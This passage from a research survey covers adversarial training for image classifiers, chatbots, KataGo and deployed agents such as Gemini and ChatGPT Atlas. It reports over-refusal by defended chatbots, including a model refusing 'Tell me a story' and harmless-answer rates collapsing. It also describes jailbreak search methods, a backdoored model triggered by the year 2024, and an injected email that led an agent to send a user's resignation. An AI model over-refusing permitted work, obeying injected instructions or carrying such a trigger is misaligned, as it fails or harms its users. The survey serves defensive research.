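At the smaller budget, the anchor preserved ten points of clean accuracy without reducing robustness. At the larger budget, it preserved the same ten points but reduced robustness by about nine. A model that had lost less than five points on validation images lost 12 on the test sets. The losses were largest on images with changes of season or lighting that were rare in training, so developers should measure the loss on images from the place where they will use the model.

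Kira and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of SuperVLAD on the same images and schedule without attacks. This copy lost 2.8 points on one test set and 6.5 on another, while the anchored model lost 9.4 and 17.0. Roughly a third of the anchored model's drop on those two sets therefore came from fine-tuning itself rather than from the attacks.

### What the measurements suggest about the cause

A shortage of training data explains more of these results than the other theories do. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 real images, clean accuracy rose by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 8.7, though training for twice as long and with larger batches may account for part of the gain. In Carmon's experiment, the same images had raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy by only 0.4 points, so most of the gain in clean accuracy probably narrowed the gap between adversarial and ordinary training.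 The disappearance of robust overfitting also supports this explanation.

Part of the loss in clean accuracy also comes from the training method. CutMix with weight averaging improved both clean and robust accuracy without new images, and so did Hou and Liu's conditional network on CIFAR-10 when it was fixed at 8/255. If the data alone had set the limit, neither method could have improved both.

Some conflict within the data is still plausible at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. If a perturbation of that size can make a horse look like a deer to people, a classifier that must call every perturbed version of the picture a horse will sometimes be wrong about real deer. But the human study measured a limit on robust accuracy, and nobody has worked out how much such cases must reduce clean accuracy. Current models have probably not reached that limit, since better images and methods still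 bring gains.

VanillaBench can't settle the question, because published models differ in many ways. The newer models on RobustBench have higher clean and robust accuracy, but many are larger, train on more images and use better methods, so the survey can't show which change helped. RobustBench also ranks models by robust accuracy, which gives developers a reason to sacrifice clean accuracy for a higher place. The average gap therefore partly reflects developers' goals.

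Measuring how much clean accuracy a particular model loses to adversarial training requires training the same network on the same images and schedule without attacks, as Hou and Liu did for two networks and Kira and colleagues did for SuperVLAD. Many of the most robust CIFAR-10 models use WideResNet-70-16 or WideResNet-94-16, but Bunzel could not find a published accuracy for a version of either trained without attacks, and proposes training one.

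## Language models, Go programs and deployed products

Recomputing an attack on an image classifier takes a few gradient passes. Attacking a chatbot can take thousands of runs of the model, and attacking a Go program can require training a second program to beat it. Developers of chatbots and Go programs therefore have a stronger reason to compute attacks once and store them.

### Why attacks on text are harder to compute

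A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens can't change by small amounts, so the attacker has to search for swaps that work. The attacker can use gradients to find promising swaps, but then has to run the model on each candidate to see whether it works. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a request.

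The right perturbation budget is also unclear, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. The synonym-swap experiments limit the number of changed words, but real attackers can write almost anything. In a jailbreak, a user rewrites a harmful request until a model trained to refuse it complies. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that someone's AI assistant will later read.

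Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful behaviour, so lower is better. Another language model often grades whether an answer is harmful, and it can be wrong. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that most of the attacks their grader marked as successful against some models may have failed.

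For language models, the counterparts of clean accuracy are scores on ordinary tasks and the share of harmless requests that the model answers. They are needed because a model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

### R2D2's pool of attack prompts

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, trained a chatbot against GCG, an automated search that uses gradients to propose token swaps. One GCG attack on a model with 7 billion weights took 20 minutes on a high-end processor, far too long to repeat for every training example. Their method, R2D2, borrows the solution from free adversarial training, which keeps old perturbations and improves them. It starts with a pool of 180 attack prompts and repeats these steps 500 times:

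1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Improve each with five GCG steps against the current weights.
3. Update the weights to make the harmful reply less likely and a refusal more likely, while also training on ordinary conversations.

Every 50 updates, a fifth of the pool restarts from scratch, which keeps the attacks varied. On average, a prompt goes about 22 updates between corrections. Running full attacks on eight prompts at every update would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours, whereas the whole training run took 128.

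GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, two of the most robust open models at the time. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, while a comparable model without R2D2 scored 6.5.

Mazeika and colleagues didn't train a version of the model on stored GCG prompts, so their experiment doesn't show how much the updates helped. They mention an earlier experiment in which Jain and colleagues trained on a static set of harmful prompts and got negative results, but the two experiments differed in many other ways.

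R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request in ordinary English. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) similarly reports that training text-scoring models against token swaps did not reliably protect them when attackers inserted whole passages. Frequently updating one type of attack during training doesn't make the training cover other types.

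### Perturbing embeddings and activations

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Unlike tokens, embeddings can change by any small amount. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, therefore ran an attack much like PGD on the embeddings of harmful requests. The attacker adds a perturbation δᵢ to the embedding of each token i, with

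‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε

and takes ten gradient steps towards a harmful answer. Nobody could type the result, since it generally matches no real text. The hope is that a model able to resist these perturbations will also resist attacks made of words.

Each attack takes 20 passes through the network, compared with 2,570 for R2D2's five GCG steps. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that their training needs 299 times less computation overall, but they assume that R2D2 made 2,000 weight updates. HarmBench gives the number as 500, which would make the saving about 75-fold.

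They compared the two methods on versions of Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight chatbot, using 40 harmful requests. To measure over-refusal, they wrote 40 harmless requests in the same style.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 100% | 7.28 | 75% | 87.5% |
| Trained with R2D2 | 42.5% | 5.74 | 0% | 60% |
| Trained on perturbed embeddings | 99% | 5.51 | 5% | 10% |

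(The text of the paper gives R2D2's PAIR figure as 40%.)

R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but complied when the user asked politely, and politeness sometimes also got it to answer harmful requests. The attack tokens changed throughout training, but the underlying harmful requests were still mostly phrased as commands, so the model had apparently learned to treat commands as dangerous as a shortcut.

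Training on embeddings can also make models refuse harmless requests. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked models 5,700 multiple-choice exam questions in chat format, the R2D2 model refused 308 and an embedding-trained Zephyr refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none. Phi-3-Mini, a smaller chatbot, answered 97.5% of the harmless requests before embedding training and 65% after one version of it. After a second version, which penalises departures from the original model's behaviour, it answered 90%.

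The gain in robustness came mainly from the attacks used in training. For the small model Gemma 2B, training on embedding attacks cut GCG's success rate from 70% to 17.5%, while the same fine-tuning without attacks cut it by only 2.5 points. Training with single-step attacks worked about as well as training with ten-step attacks, though the researchers tested the single-step version only against GCG.

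*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains why resistance to impossible inputs protects against real text attacks. For a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, it proves an upper bound on the model's error under text attacks. The bound falls as the embedding perturbations used in training get larger. In practice, the protection is still incomplete. PAIR succeeded 77.5% of the time against an embedding-trained Mistral 7B, down from 90%. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a later method called MixAT adds some real text attacks to the embedding attacks and improves robustness at a similar running time.

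Sheshadri and colleagues also perturb activations, the values that pass between a network's layers. One reason to attack inside the network is that a search over prompts may never find the input that triggers a hidden behaviour. They cite a model trained to misbehave when prompts indicated that the year was 2024. Ordinary adversarial training could even strengthen that model's misbehaviour.

For Llama 3 8B, they compared refusal training alone with refusal training under fresh perturbations of both embeddings and activations. The attack that worked best on the original model succeeded 48.8% of the time before training, 13.5% after refusal training alone and 6.8% after training with perturbations. PAIR's success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% with refusal training alone, but fell to 3.3% with perturbations. The model trained with perturbations still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, and its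 score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Training with perturbations took nine times as many passes as refusal training alone, compared with more than 6,500 times as many for R2D2 in their Llama 2 experiments.

### Self-play between attacker and defender

None of these experiments includes a model trained on stored attacks for comparison. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a direct comparison. In its method, one language model plays both attacker and defender and learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to get past the defender, or a harmless one to look suspicious, and the defender answers. A separate classifier judges the exchange, and the defender loses points both for harmful answers and for refusing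 harmless requests.

The method has a theoretical guarantee. If a plain refusal always earns the defender a reward of zero, the defender can get at least zero whatever the attacker writes, so no prompt can push the reward below zero if training reaches a Nash equilibrium. The guarantee means little unless the reward model judges safety correctly, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

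They used Qwen2.5-14B to compare self-play with the same kind of training on a fixed set of attacks. They also trained some versions on ordinary conversations to preserve the quality of the model's answers. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's.

| Training | Success of WildJailbreak prompts | Success of HarmBench attacks | Harmless requests answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
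|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 8.3% | 96.8% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and conversations | 50.5% | 8.4% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and conversations | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

Training on stored attacks made the model more robust than no defence, unlike on census records, but self-play roughly doubled the improvement on WildJailbreak. Adding ordinary conversations restored the quality of the answers but lost some robustness. Self-play took 44 to 48% longer than training on stored attacks, a far smaller increase than PGD training requires for images. With conversations included, the two methods took about the same time.

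The defender trained on fixed attacks soon defended against almost all of them, so its training score was a poor measure of its weakness on other prompts. Freezing the defender also made the attacker worse. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play.

All the prompts in the table came from stored benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also ran new attacks on the original model and the self-play model. PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% on the original model to 10.8% on the self-play model. X-Teaming plans attacks over several turns of conversation, and its success rate fell only from 76% to 66%. They didn't run these attacks on the model trained on fixed attacks, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from updating the attacker.

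Liu and colleagues also tested activation-based training and found severe over-refusal. On a set of harmless questions, the share that Llama 3.1 8B answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%, and the share that Qwen2.5-7B answered fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 99.8% for a closely related Llama model on their own harmless requests. The choice of questions probably doesn't fully explain such a large difference, which makes any single figure for over-refusal hard to trust.

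### Nine rounds of attack and retraining in Go

In 2023, researchers trained an otherwise weak opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. It got KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group, a threat that amateurs can learn to spot. The attack worked even though Go should be an easier place to build a robust system, since the rules limit the attacker to legal moves and the best programs play far better than any person.

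KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions based on this attack, and later added positions from newer attacks. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against it. They also ran their own defence, alternating for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining KataGo. The table shows how the defended programs did against attackers trained to beat them. "Search" is the number of search steps, called visits, that KataGo takes before each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play.

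| Defended program | New attacker | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New strategy, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring strategy | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring strategy | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

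Repeated retraining did help. Each version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers, so the defence did not cycle as it did in the linear example. Tseng and colleagues credit this to a training window long enough to keep games from every earlier round. The separately trained attacker also won few games once KataGo searched deeply, but training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. The final-round attacker, which took 26%, still won often against very deep search.

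The new attacks mostly used the same idea with differently shaped rings. A person who understands the idea can defend against all of them about equally well, but KataGo seems to have learned each shape separately. Replacing its convolutional network with a transformer did not help. An attacker beat that version in 78% of games.

Within a round, KataGo trained against a frozen attacker until its win rate stopped improving. The attacks therefore became outdated during each round, with only nine refreshes overall. More frequent refreshes would have required more computation, and the attacker's side already took 18 times as much as the defender's. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster attack methods might allow training against enough different strategies to cover the whole family.

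### Gemini and injected instructions

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how Google DeepMind used adversarial training on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5, since superseded, to teach it to ignore instructions hidden in emails and other retrieved data. The researchers generated varied conversations, used automated attacks to produce thousands of successful injections, and paired each with a safe response that carried out the user's original request. They then trained Gemini on this stored dataset. The company also used reinforcement learning on attacks, but Shi and colleagues don't say whether those attacks changed as the model learned.

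In these tests, an attacker tries to make the model leak a user's passport number through an email or calendar tool. On 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. New injections optimised against Gemini 2.5 succeeded much more often on that model.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
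|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (natural language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic (natural language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The training nearly eliminated random-token attacks on both tools, but gave little protection against the best natural-language attack on the calendar. That attack took about 2,000 queries to develop, which a determined attacker could manage. Shi and colleagues write that without the new attacks, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

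The 18% figure is not strictly comparable with those in the table, because the stored test averaged over many injections and used other tools, while the table reports the best injection each method found. Selecting the best injection raises the rate, but an attacker would also select the best one.

New attacks are not always stronger than older ones. Shi and colleagues tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, such as filters and added warnings. Attacks optimised against the defended model did at least as well as older attacks in 16 of 24 cases but worse in the other eight, possibly because of an effect like gradient masking.

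Laboratory studies found similar gaps between stored and new attacks. In *SecOPD* (2026), stored injections succeeded 28.9% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, while an attacker optimised against the model succeeded 94.0% of the time. The paper's own defence reduced those figures to 1.3% and 9.0%, so good results on stored attacks are not always misleading. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two defences on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. An attacker trained on the target succeeded 57.4% of the time against the defence that did better on stored attacks, and 37.0% of the time against the other defence.

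Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of usefulness. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1,392 on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers, level with other leading models. But Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than its predecessor, which could hide a small loss, and the report gives no scores for a version trained without the adversarial data.

Warning the model in the prompt not to reveal private information cut the best calendar attack's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning cut it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so in this scenario the warning helped far more than adversarial training. But it might stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to, and Shi and colleagues suspect it would work less well against more complicated attacks.

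### OpenAI's browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that can click, type and read email for the user. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI describes a process closer to training on fresh attacks. A language model learns to write prompt injections through reinforcement learning. Before settling on an injection, the model can test it in a simulator and use the agent's reasoning and actions as feedback, which outside attackers cannot see in full. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, focusing on attacks that currently succeed.

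In December 2025, after the attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. In one example, a malicious email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. OpenAI calls the retraining continuous but gives no schedule, and it doesn't expect prompt injection to ever be fully solved.

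The announcement gives no attack success rates from before or after retraining, and no figures for harmless tasks that the agent wrongly refused. Tests with newly trained attackers exposed the weaknesses in KataGo and Gemini 2.5, but readers cannot tell from the announcement whether such an attacker would do any worse against the updated agent. Google DeepMind did publish such a test, but used the same attack methods in training and evaluation, and Shi and colleagues accept that protection against unknown methods is impossible to quantify.

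Neither company compared two copies of a model that differed only in whether training used stored or updated attacks. Their tests also can't show how often real attacks succeed. Google DeepMind tested Gemini without the filters used in its products, so an attack that worked in the laboratory might fail against a user of those products. Outside attackers may also have methods that neither company has tried.
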